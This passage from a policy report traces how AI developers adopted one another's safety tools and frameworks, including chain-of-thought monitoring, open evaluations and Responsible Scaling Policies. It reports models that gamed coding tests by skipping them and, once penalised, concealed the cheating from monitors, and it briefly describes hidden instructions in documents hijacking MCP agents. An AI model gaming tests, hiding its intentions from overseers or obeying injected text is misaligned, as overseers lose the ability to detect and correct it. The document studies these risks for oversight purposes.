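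Checking compliance is also much harder in AI. A browser can verify a certificate in a fraction of a second, but no automated check can confirm that a developer searched hard enough for dangerous abilities in its model. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because American law required chemical plants to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they had signed the code. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Outsiders have no ten-year record, in common units, of how dangerous each AI developer's models were and what the developer did about it.

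The chemical industry's motives are the closest match to those of AI developers, because companies in both industries share a reputation. This gives careful companies a reason to raise everyone's standards and careless ones a reason to sign whatever the careful ones publish. Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, which should make it easier for them to watch one another, but unlike nuclear operators they compete fiercely.

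The older standards also stayed useful long enough for late adopters to benefit. Bohlin's basic seat belt design has lasted since 1959, so a carmaker that adopted it fifteen years late still got a good belt. A test for dangerous AI capabilities may be out of date within a year, and a rival that takes two years to adopt it will have released several models by then.

Finally, seat belts and web encryption improve safety even when adoption is partial, because each seat belt protects its wearer and each encrypted site protects its own visitors. A web on which 95% of page loads are encrypted counts as a success. But a rule against releasing dangerous models could fail even if 95% of developers followed it, because one careless developer could still release such a model.

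## Which open safety tools and protocols from AI developers have others taken up?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), perhaps the most widely adopted open standard from an AI developer, has little to do with safety. It is a common format that lets AI models use outside tools and data, such as a company's calendar or customer records. Anthropic published it in November 2024. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025, and Google followed in April. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, according to Particle News. Anthropic's closest competitors will evidently use its standards when that helps their own products, so MCP is a useful comparison for safety standards that benefit them less.

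### Why rivals adopted MCP

Before MCP, each combination of a model and a company's tool needed its own connecting software, as The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins* explains. Ten AI platforms and 200 tools would need 2,000 such links. With a shared format, each platform and each tool needs only one, or 210 in total. MCP also has a strong network effect, since every tool that supports it makes it more valuable to every platform.

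By the end of 2025 there were more than 10,000 MCP servers, which are programs that give models access to a tool or data source. A rival with its own format would have had to persuade the developers of these servers to rebuild them. By May 2026 MCP had more than 110 million downloads a month, though automated systems can download the same package many times a day. Support in ChatGPT and Gemini is better evidence of adoption, because OpenAI and Google had to change their own products.

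MCP's adoption is weaker evidence about the influence of a dominant developer, because ChatGPT had far more users than Claude when Anthropic published the protocol. The company with the smaller network opened its format, as Katz and Shapiro's model would predict. Its rivals seem to have adopted MCP because it solved a problem they shared.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave up sole control of MCP by donating it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open agent. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, lists eight founding members at the $350,000 level, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI said it donated its format partly so that no single company would control it as adoption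 grew. A company that builds its products around a rival's format risks the rival later changing it to suit itself, and neutral control reduces that risk.

The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, among them Huawei and Lenovo, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). In October it took on four more projects, bringing the total to ten, as the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported:

- Agent Skills, from Anthropic, packages instructions and scripts that an agent can load when it needs them.
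- Open Responses, from OpenAI, is a common format for sending requests to different companies' models.
- OpenEnv, from the AI platform Hugging Face, is a framework for building the environments in which agents train. It uses MCP as the agent's interface.
- OpenSandbox, from Alibaba, runs agents and their code in isolation.

Agent Skills has spread in much the same way as MCP. Anthropic launched it in autumn 2025, and by March 2026 OpenAI was offering reusable agent skills to developers, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Extends the Responses API to Serve as a Foundation* (2026). Antipov (2026) reports in *Разработчики ликуют, юристы плачут* that Anthropic now counts more than 70 platforms that support the format, including ChatGPT.

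Of the four, OpenSandbox has the clearest safety use, since it can limit an agent's access to files and networks. But none of the four restricts which models a company may release. MCP also creates dangers of its own, and *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) has a separate list of MCP threats. An agent that can read customer records through MCP can also leak them if an attacker hides instructions in a document the agent opens.

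### Tests that work without a rival's consent

Outsiders can use testing tools on a company's model even if the company has not adopted them, which is an unusual advantage among safety tools.

The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free toolkit for writing and running tests of AI models, in May 2024. A researcher sets the tasks, the scoring rules and the tools the model may use, such as a command line, and can then run the same test on models from different companies. Government testers use Inspect themselves, so researchers can give them tests written in it directly. It probably also helps adoption that the toolkit is maintained by a government, which sells no models.

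Anthropic built Petri, its open auditing tool, on top of Inspect and released it in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to investigate, and one model plays the user and simulates any tools the scenario requires. A second model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic's first trial covered 14 models, including some from rivals. The UK institute used an early version of Petri in its testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

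OpenAI's CoT-Control, an open set of more than 14,000 tasks, tests whether models can disguise their reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers have another model read this text for signs of misbehaviour, which works only if the first model cannot easily control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control in March 2026. In one task, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning.

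The first results covered more than 13 models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. DeepSeek R1 controlled its reasoning 0.1% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 36.1%, while most models scored below 10%. OpenAI also published a score for GPT-5.4 Thinking in its system card, the safety document released with the model. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning ran to 10,000 characters.

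The CoT-Control test has since exposed a possible weakness in another company's model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist. An open test can therefore put pressure on a rival that has never agreed to use it.

These tools have reached system cards and government testing, which is further than many published safety tools get. But reporting a score in a system card commits a company only to measuring something. Publishing a CoT-Control score of 0.3%, for example, doesn't commit a developer to any particular action if a later model scores 30%. The tool would govern releases only if the company also named a score at which it would hold a model back.

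### Filters spread mainly below the frontier

Safety classifiers such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is free, have spread because they are convenient. Businesses that run open-weight models need them most, because those models can run without the filters that companies such as OpenAI and Google apply to their own services. Nvidia further trained Llama Guard to make its own classifier. Google and IBM later adopted the idea of giving away a safety classifier, but released their own, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, instead of adopting Meta's.

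OpenAI followed in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard. Llama Guard has a built-in list of harms, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy written by the user and reasons about whether a message breaks it. That suits online platforms whose rules differ, and the chat service Discord was among its early testers. A platform can also change its policy without retraining the model, although the extra reasoning makes each check slower and more expensive.

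A free filter still has to suit the requests it screens. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of the rest will block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones. A large developer can reduce these errors by training a filter on its own users' requests, which gives it a reason to build one even when a rival's is free.

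The leading developers appear to share a general approach to safeguards while keeping their own versions private. In *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Google's safeguards for the model include several kinds of classifier, probes of the model's internal activity and monitors that read its reasoning. He calls these methods standard and says Google kept the details vague to protect trade secrets.

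A model's release is also more likely to depend on these private filters than on open ones. Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the company's danger thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it added protections before releasing the model publicly. If a rival's open classifier had been good enough, Google's use of it would have been strong evidence of substantive adoption. But attackers can study a published filter, so developers may be least willing to share their most important ones.

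### Marks on AI-made media

Standards for marking AI-made images and video do have a network effect. Content Credentials, a signed record of origin, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organisations founded the coalition in 2021, before any AI developer had a popular image generator. OpenAI began attaching the records to DALL-E 3 images in February 2024. Google joined the coalition's steering committee that month, and OpenAI joined it in May.

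Leading AI developers have adopted the standard in their products, but they mostly followed the lead of media and software companies. An image can easily lose its record, because screenshots don't keep it and some websites strip it from uploads. If 80% of generated images carry a record when they leave the generator, and half of those lose it before reaching a reader, only 40% arrive with one. The reader then benefits only if the website or phone displays the record, so adoption by websites and device makers matters as much as adoption by AI companies.

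Google's SynthID places a mark in the content itself. For images, it makes small changes to the pixels that people don't notice but a detector can find, even after some editing. For text, it slightly shifts the model's choice of words according to a secret key. Google published the text version in October 2024, so any developer can use it. At first, Google kept the image version for its own products and selected partners. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to use SynthID to mark videos from its Cosmos models.

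Publishing the text code did not create a common mark, because each developer can choose its own key and a detector built for one key will not recognise text marked with another. If ten companies adopted the code with separate keys, a newspaper would need ten detectors to check an article. Sharing the keys would solve this, but would also help people remove or forge the marks. The benefit of adopting the code is therefore smaller than with MCP, where any tool can work with any platform. Even universal marking would show only where content came from, which has no obvious bearing on whether a powerful model is safe to release.

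### Guidelines without a built-in user

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group involving Nvidia and Cisco, introduced its SAFE guidelines and several open tools for securing AI agents. Kerravala (2026) argues in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that technologies spread faster when they are open and interoperable, as computer networking did.

That argument applies better to the alliance's tools than to its guidelines. Companies benefit from sharing a networking standard because their equipment can communicate, but a bank gets no technical benefit when another bank follows the same security advice. The guidelines are also written for businesses that deploy AI and do not cover when a frontier developer should hold back a model. Joining the alliance counts as endorsement, the lowest level of adoption. A business would show substantive adoption if, for example, it refused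 to deploy an agent that failed to meet the guidelines, but four months is a short time for such cases to appear.

### A practice with a price

Adopting a tool or protocol requires little of a company, so a better test of a developer's influence is whether others follow its advice on training. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* advised developers not to put strong pressure on what a model writes in its chain of thought during training, even when the model writes about cheating.

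The advice came from an experiment in which a model had to complete a piece of software so that it passed a set of automated tests. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by making the program skip the tests, and often described its plan openly in phrases such as "Let's hack". OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, monitor the work, and GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions.

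OpenAI then reduced the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less and completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor missed almost all the remaining cheating, because the model had learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning.

A developer that follows the advice gives up the small gain in performance. Because unrestricted reasoning can break the company's own content rules, the developer may also have to hide it from customers or pay for another model to summarise it. In return, it keeps a way to detect when its models are cheating. Because the developer itself benefits, the practice is more attractive than a pause in development, which mostly benefits others. By the earlier formula, a company could find the practice worthwhile even if no rival adopted it.

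Support soon extended beyond OpenAI. In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a joint paper on monitoring AI reasoning, which Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever endorsed, according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* Galetti (2026) notes in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation* that the paper recommended developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor reasoning. This looks more like a norm spreading through a profession than rivals copying a leader. The researchers who signed the paper did not commit their employers to following it.

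Google has since made the practice company policy. In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, as Mowshowitz quotes it, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors and urges the rest of the industry to preserve readable reasoning.

Google also had its own evidence. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. According to the passage of the safety report that Cheng quotes, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

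Anyone counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, although it had probably increased. If the signs in the solutions are accurate, there were 126 cases of cheating by the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. This result, from a different company's model, supports OpenAI's advice.

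### Three companies broke the rule by accident

Anthropic and OpenAI have also exposed models' reasoning to the systems that score the models during training. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, describes Anthropic's cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* and examines OpenAI's in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

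| Developer | Models | Extent of exposure | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Unclear priorities about avoiding it |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% of training episodes | A separate technical error |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Thinking, among others | 1.5% of episodes in the affected training, for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Scoring models could read the reasoning |
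| Google | A small research run | Not given | A penalty reached the reasoning |

Redwood estimates that Anthropic could have noticed the largest of these errors in a few hours of work and built a fairly reliable safeguard against it in a couple of weeks. If 8% of episodes were faulty, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly have included at least one faulty episode. The same check would have had only about a 1% chance of catching an error that affected 0.01% of episodes.

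Redwood attributes Anthropic's failures partly to the low priority it gave the practice, since its published risk assessments relied little on readable reasoning. OpenAI has more at stake. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the ability to monitor models a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that its work is safe enough to go ahead. Of the standards discussed here, this practice comes closest to governing a developer's decisions about its models. OpenAI found its own errors after building a system to search past training for them.

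OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little damage, partly because its measure of how well monitors work had stayed fairly constant. Redwood mostly agreed. It said that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the models, but that the tests could have missed a rare effect. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every 1,000 affected episodes and lost reward each time, it might learn to stop mentioning the goal, even though this would involve only 0.0015% of all episodes.

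Outsiders have little chance of checking compliance themselves. In its article on Anthropic, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free from such pressure, but OpenAI later disclosed that it had not entirely succeeded. Redwood learned of the errors at both companies because the companies reported them.

Those disclosures are still some evidence of a shared norm. Finnemore and Sikkink suggested looking at how those who break a norm explain themselves, and all three companies treated the exposure as something to investigate or avoid. The norm seems to come from a mixture of professional agreement, private benefit and learning from experiments. OpenAI's early advice may have sped up its adoption, but other companies could have reached the same conclusion from their own results.

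### Keeping the rule may not keep reasoning readable

A company can follow OpenAI's advice exactly and still produce a model that is hard to monitor. Redwood warns that rewarding a model for its final answers can change how it reasons, and that a new model trained on an older model's outputs may pick up the older model's habits. Redwood therefore thinks critics should not focus too heavily on accidental scoring of the reasoning.

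Changes to the design of models may matter more. OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Galetti explains that the model passes an intermediate result through its network several times before it writes the next piece of text. The model can then do more of its work without showing it in the chain of thought. The joint paper asked companies to consider this kind of development decision carefully. OpenAI's 2025 advice concerned penalties during training, so the technique does not break it.

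OpenAI has become less optimistic about monitoring. In the March 2026 study behind CoT-Control, one common form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) made models more than ten times worse at controlling their reasoning. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase that control, and that some design changes help models reason without writing anything down. It expects monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from the UK institute's testing that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

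## Did other developers follow Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy?

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had been able to "set an example for the ecosystem" with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), according to the council's transcript. Eleven other companies have since published policies of the same kind. That number alone is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because a company can copy a policy with little effort and may have its own reasons to publish one.

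### What the policy promised

The version of the policy that Anthropic (2023) adopted on 19 September 2023 covers only catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. A catastrophe here means thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy ranks models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scheme loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs.

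| Level | What the model can do | Security | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliably to be useful | Protection against opportunistic attackers | Published test results, rules for users, training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on its own at a low level | Criminals are unlikely to be able to steal the model, and states can do so only at significant expense | Intensive testing by experts, automated detection of misuse |
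| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined |

Anthropic put Claude 2, its latest model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it gave substantially more help with mass harm than search engines and textbooks do, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic counted any ability that someone could bring out with further work costing less than 1% as much as the original training. Otherwise, a model might seem safe only because nobody had tried hard enough to bring out its dangerous abilities.

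Anthropic also committed to pause training or delay a release whenever its models' abilities outran its precautions. For example, if a model reached ASL-3 while the company could still stop only opportunistic attackers, Anthropic would have to wait until it had better security. It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, so that it would always have a rule for the next step. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says that the company wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies and that this motivated it to publish its own.

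### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

OpenAI was the first to follow. On 26 October 2023, five weeks after Anthropic published its policy, OpenAI (2023) announced that it was developing a Preparedness Framework. It published the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul.

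The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May, and sixteen companies signed up to it. The companies promised to publish frameworks, set thresholds for risk and halt models that posed extreme risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. They gave themselves until the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, to publish the frameworks. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promises but said that governments would have to back them with regulation.

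| Date | Event | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the RSP | 0 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes a trial version of its framework | 3 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its framework | 8 |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise frameworks in Seoul | 8 |
| February 2025 | Meta publishes its framework and xAI a draft | 17 |
| March 2025 | METR counts twelve frameworks | 18 |
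| August 2025 | xAI publishes its final version | 23 |

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI governance research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* also lists 11 besides Anthropic: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

Four more companies signed the commitments after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty, and twelve of the twenty kept their promise. METR names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

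METR counted twelve safety frameworks in March 2025, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still found twelve in September 2026. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to publish one. If the norm were spreading on its own, a few more companies would probably have adopted it in those eighteen months.

### What the followers copied

The frameworks share a basic structure. In a December 2025 comparison, METR found that all twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Only nine set capability thresholds. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

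Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft include thresholds and conditions for both kinds of halt. Five of the eleven followers therefore reproduced the main parts of Anthropic's original policy, at least on paper.

METR recorded whether each element was present, but not how firm it was. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, tried to measure firmness as well in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored the twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, most of which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. A company that "may consider" a step scores lower than one that commits to it.

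Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Score from copying the best of every framework |
|---|---|---|---|
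| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The weakest points are similar across the industry. Nine companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against a model escaping its developer's control was 6%. No company scored above 50% on a clear commitment to halt development when safeguards fall short, which was the central promise of Anthropic's original policy.

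Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets, so the low totals are less informative than the gap between the median score and the score a company could reach by copying the others' practices. That gap is widest in governance. Anthropic's framework has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions to train or release models. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having such an executive, and ten scored zero for having an oversight body other than the board of directors, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. One likely reason is that an officer who can refuse a release may cost the company money.

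Companies other than the leaders (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% both for its risk committee and for committing to annual outside audits. Nvidia promised regular safety drills, and Amazon described its security in the most detail.

The leaders might learn from these companies. But Stelling and colleagues suggest another explanation: companies outside the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they promise. A company that doesn't expect to build a dangerous model gives up little by writing a strict rule about dangerous models. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, so it is unsurprising that the framework does well on SaferAI's criteria.

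Publishing a framework does not guarantee a much better grade from outside reviewers than publishing none. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute wrote that Meta had set its threshold for triggering safeguards too high, and that xAI had set numerical thresholds without specifying what would happen if a model crossed them. In the institute's July 2026 grades for safety frameworks, xAI received a D, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not published a framework, each received a D−.

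### Changes that developers did not announce

A company can also follow a leader's policy at first and then move away from it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the twelve frameworks that could be retrieved, along with any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Zhu then compared successive versions and recorded whether each promise had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

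For each change that affected what a company had to do, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn of it. Eight revisions that came with an explanation contained 392 such changes. The developers clearly disclosed 140, hinted at 134, and did not mention 118. One kind of hint was to say that safeguard requirements had become more flexible without specifying which ones. The developers therefore did not clearly disclose 64% of the changes, or 30% if hints count as disclosure.

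| Revision | Changes that mattered | Not clearly disclosed | Altered promises that became weaker, disappeared or moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 93% |
| OpenAI trial version to 2 | 42 | 57% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 46% |
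| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 73% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | No explanation published | 65% |

One of the undisclosed changes was to Anthropic's promise to pause. In version 2.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to October 2024, the company replaced the original wording with a commitment to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it needed ASL-3 safeguards and did not have them ready. Zhu found nothing about this in Anthropic's explanation of the revision. Anthropic had already softened the promise before Meta and xAI published their frameworks.

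Google DeepMind made a threshold vaguer in version 3.0, although its announcement said it had sharpened its definitions. The company had previously given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of dangerous acceleration. The new version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Across all the revisions Zhu traced, 75% of altered promises became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. That figure excludes 173 new promises. With those included, about 250 promises were new or stronger, and about 230 were weaker, removed or moved. The additions may not make up for the losses, since a new reporting duty is a poor substitute for a promise to stop.

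Zhu also found that developers failed to clearly disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a promise, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. Most of this difference comes from changes that developers only hinted at vaguely, since the shares they never mentioned were similar, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings.

The figures depend on judgement, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the first classification and all of the repeat checks. Two of them reclassified a sample and put the undisclosed share at 52% and 55%, compared with 58% in Zhu's own classification. The disagreements were mostly about whether a vague explanation counted as disclosure, so the finding that about 30% of changes went unmentioned is probably more reliable.

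### Whether companies did what they had written

xAI is the clearest known case of a developer failing to follow its own safety framework. Stelling and colleagues report that the framework committed xAI to sharing test results, but the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes its tests. Grok 4's results on hacking tests also exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published in August 2025, did not include those thresholds.

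Other companies have put real effort into safety protections. Anthropic had its ASL-3 protections in place by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund. They include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and stronger security. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of the RSP, has stressed how much work they took. Both these protections and the ones Google added to Gemini 4 Argon count as substantive adoption.

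It is difficult to know how often a framework changes a company's decision, because outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own reports of when one has. Seven of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero on internal audits. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results, but its leaders can decide without the group. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body, if any, at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of senior executives.

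### Did Anthropic cause the others to follow?

Only OpenAI followed Anthropic within a few months, although Amodei said that the other companies "all followed suit" in that time. Google DeepMind took eight months and Meta took 17. Being first also doesn't show that Anthropic caused the others to follow, and Anthropic itself credited earlier influences. In its 2023 document, it wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, and ARC Evals (later METR) were developing. It also cited policy proposals that governments in Britain, the European Union and the United States were working on.

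The best evidence about the first follower, OpenAI, is its October 2023 announcement. OpenAI said it had not called its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy because models can become much more capable without becoming much larger. This shows that OpenAI knew of the idea and expected readers to compare the two policies. But ARC Evals also used the term, and it had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before Anthropic published its policy. OpenAI also already had a joint board with Microsoft that approved releases of its most capable models, and it said that lessons from the board's review of GPT-4 would shape the new framework.

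The announcement was also an update for the UK's AI safety summit, and the British government was itself promoting "Responsible Capability Scaling". OpenAI would probably have published some policy of this kind without Anthropic, though perhaps later or in a different form.

Staff ties do not show whether other developers followed Anthropic's policy. Amodei and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, so people at OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC Evals may have shared some of these ideas before any of them wrote a policy.

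The timing suggests that the Seoul summit prompted the later companies to publish frameworks. Two companies published in the eight months between Anthropic's policy and the summit. Nine more did in the ten months after the summit, and Meta and xAI published in the month of the deadline set in the summit's commitments. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the commitments or published a framework. If Anthropic's example had been enough by itself, some companies would probably have followed it without signing anything. This comparison is imperfect, because companies already willing to publish were also more likely to sign.

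Anthropic may still have influenced the later companies through the summit. The signatories made commitments much like those in Anthropic's policy, and by then officials could point to three published frameworks as evidence that the idea was practical. But Anthropic's acknowledgements show that governments were working on similar proposals before it published its policy. METR, which offers developers draft frameworks and advice, was another common source. Expected regulation matters more for recent versions. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

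The wording of the frameworks partly supports Amodei's account. Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The second version of OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The companies had no obvious need to choose the same figures, and xAI chose 100 deaths or $1 billion. OpenAI probably took its figures from Anthropic or from a source both used.

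Other phrases suggest that the followers also learned from one another. OpenAI and Meta both decide which risks to cover by asking whether the harm would be "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable", and neither phrase appears in Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. Microsoft rates its models' dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, which is closer to OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" than to Anthropic's numbered levels. Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, which seems right about the general structure, but the details came from several places.

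Anthropic therefore probably influenced the form of OpenAI's framework, and perhaps its timing. It deserves less credit for the nine frameworks that followed the Seoul summit, where governments got developers to make a public promise with a deadline.

One later change fits the pattern of a leader and its followers well, but it weakened the frameworks. In 2023 Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to justify its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund report that the second version of the RSP broadened this exception, so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

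In 2025 OpenAI added a similar clause, and later that year Google DeepMind began allowing itself to consider how much risk it would add compared with its competitors, according to Zhu. Both may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have worried about the same rivals. Stelling and colleagues warn that such clauses make the companies' standards depend on one another, so when one developer lowers its safeguards, the others have grounds to lower theirs.

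## What does a leader do when others do not match its standard?

Few other developers made a firm promise like Anthropic's original one to stop if its models became too dangerous. A leader in that position can keep its promise alone, make it depend on what its rivals do, or drop it, and Anthropic has tried all three.

### The exit in the footnotes

In the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Anthropic would consult governments before using the exception and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

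Anthropic later widened the exception to cover cases where rivals lacked equivalent protection. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards in those cases because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

This exception was in a footnote, while the main text still required Anthropic to stop training any model as capable as one it could not yet secure, and to delete a model's weights if no interim protection was good enough. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, conclude that every commitment in the old policy was conditional in principle. But many readers had taken the commitment to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

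### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. It also separated the safeguards Anthropic will apply whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The table follows the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a light revision from April.

| What a model can do | What Anthropic plans to do regardless | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
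|---|---|---|
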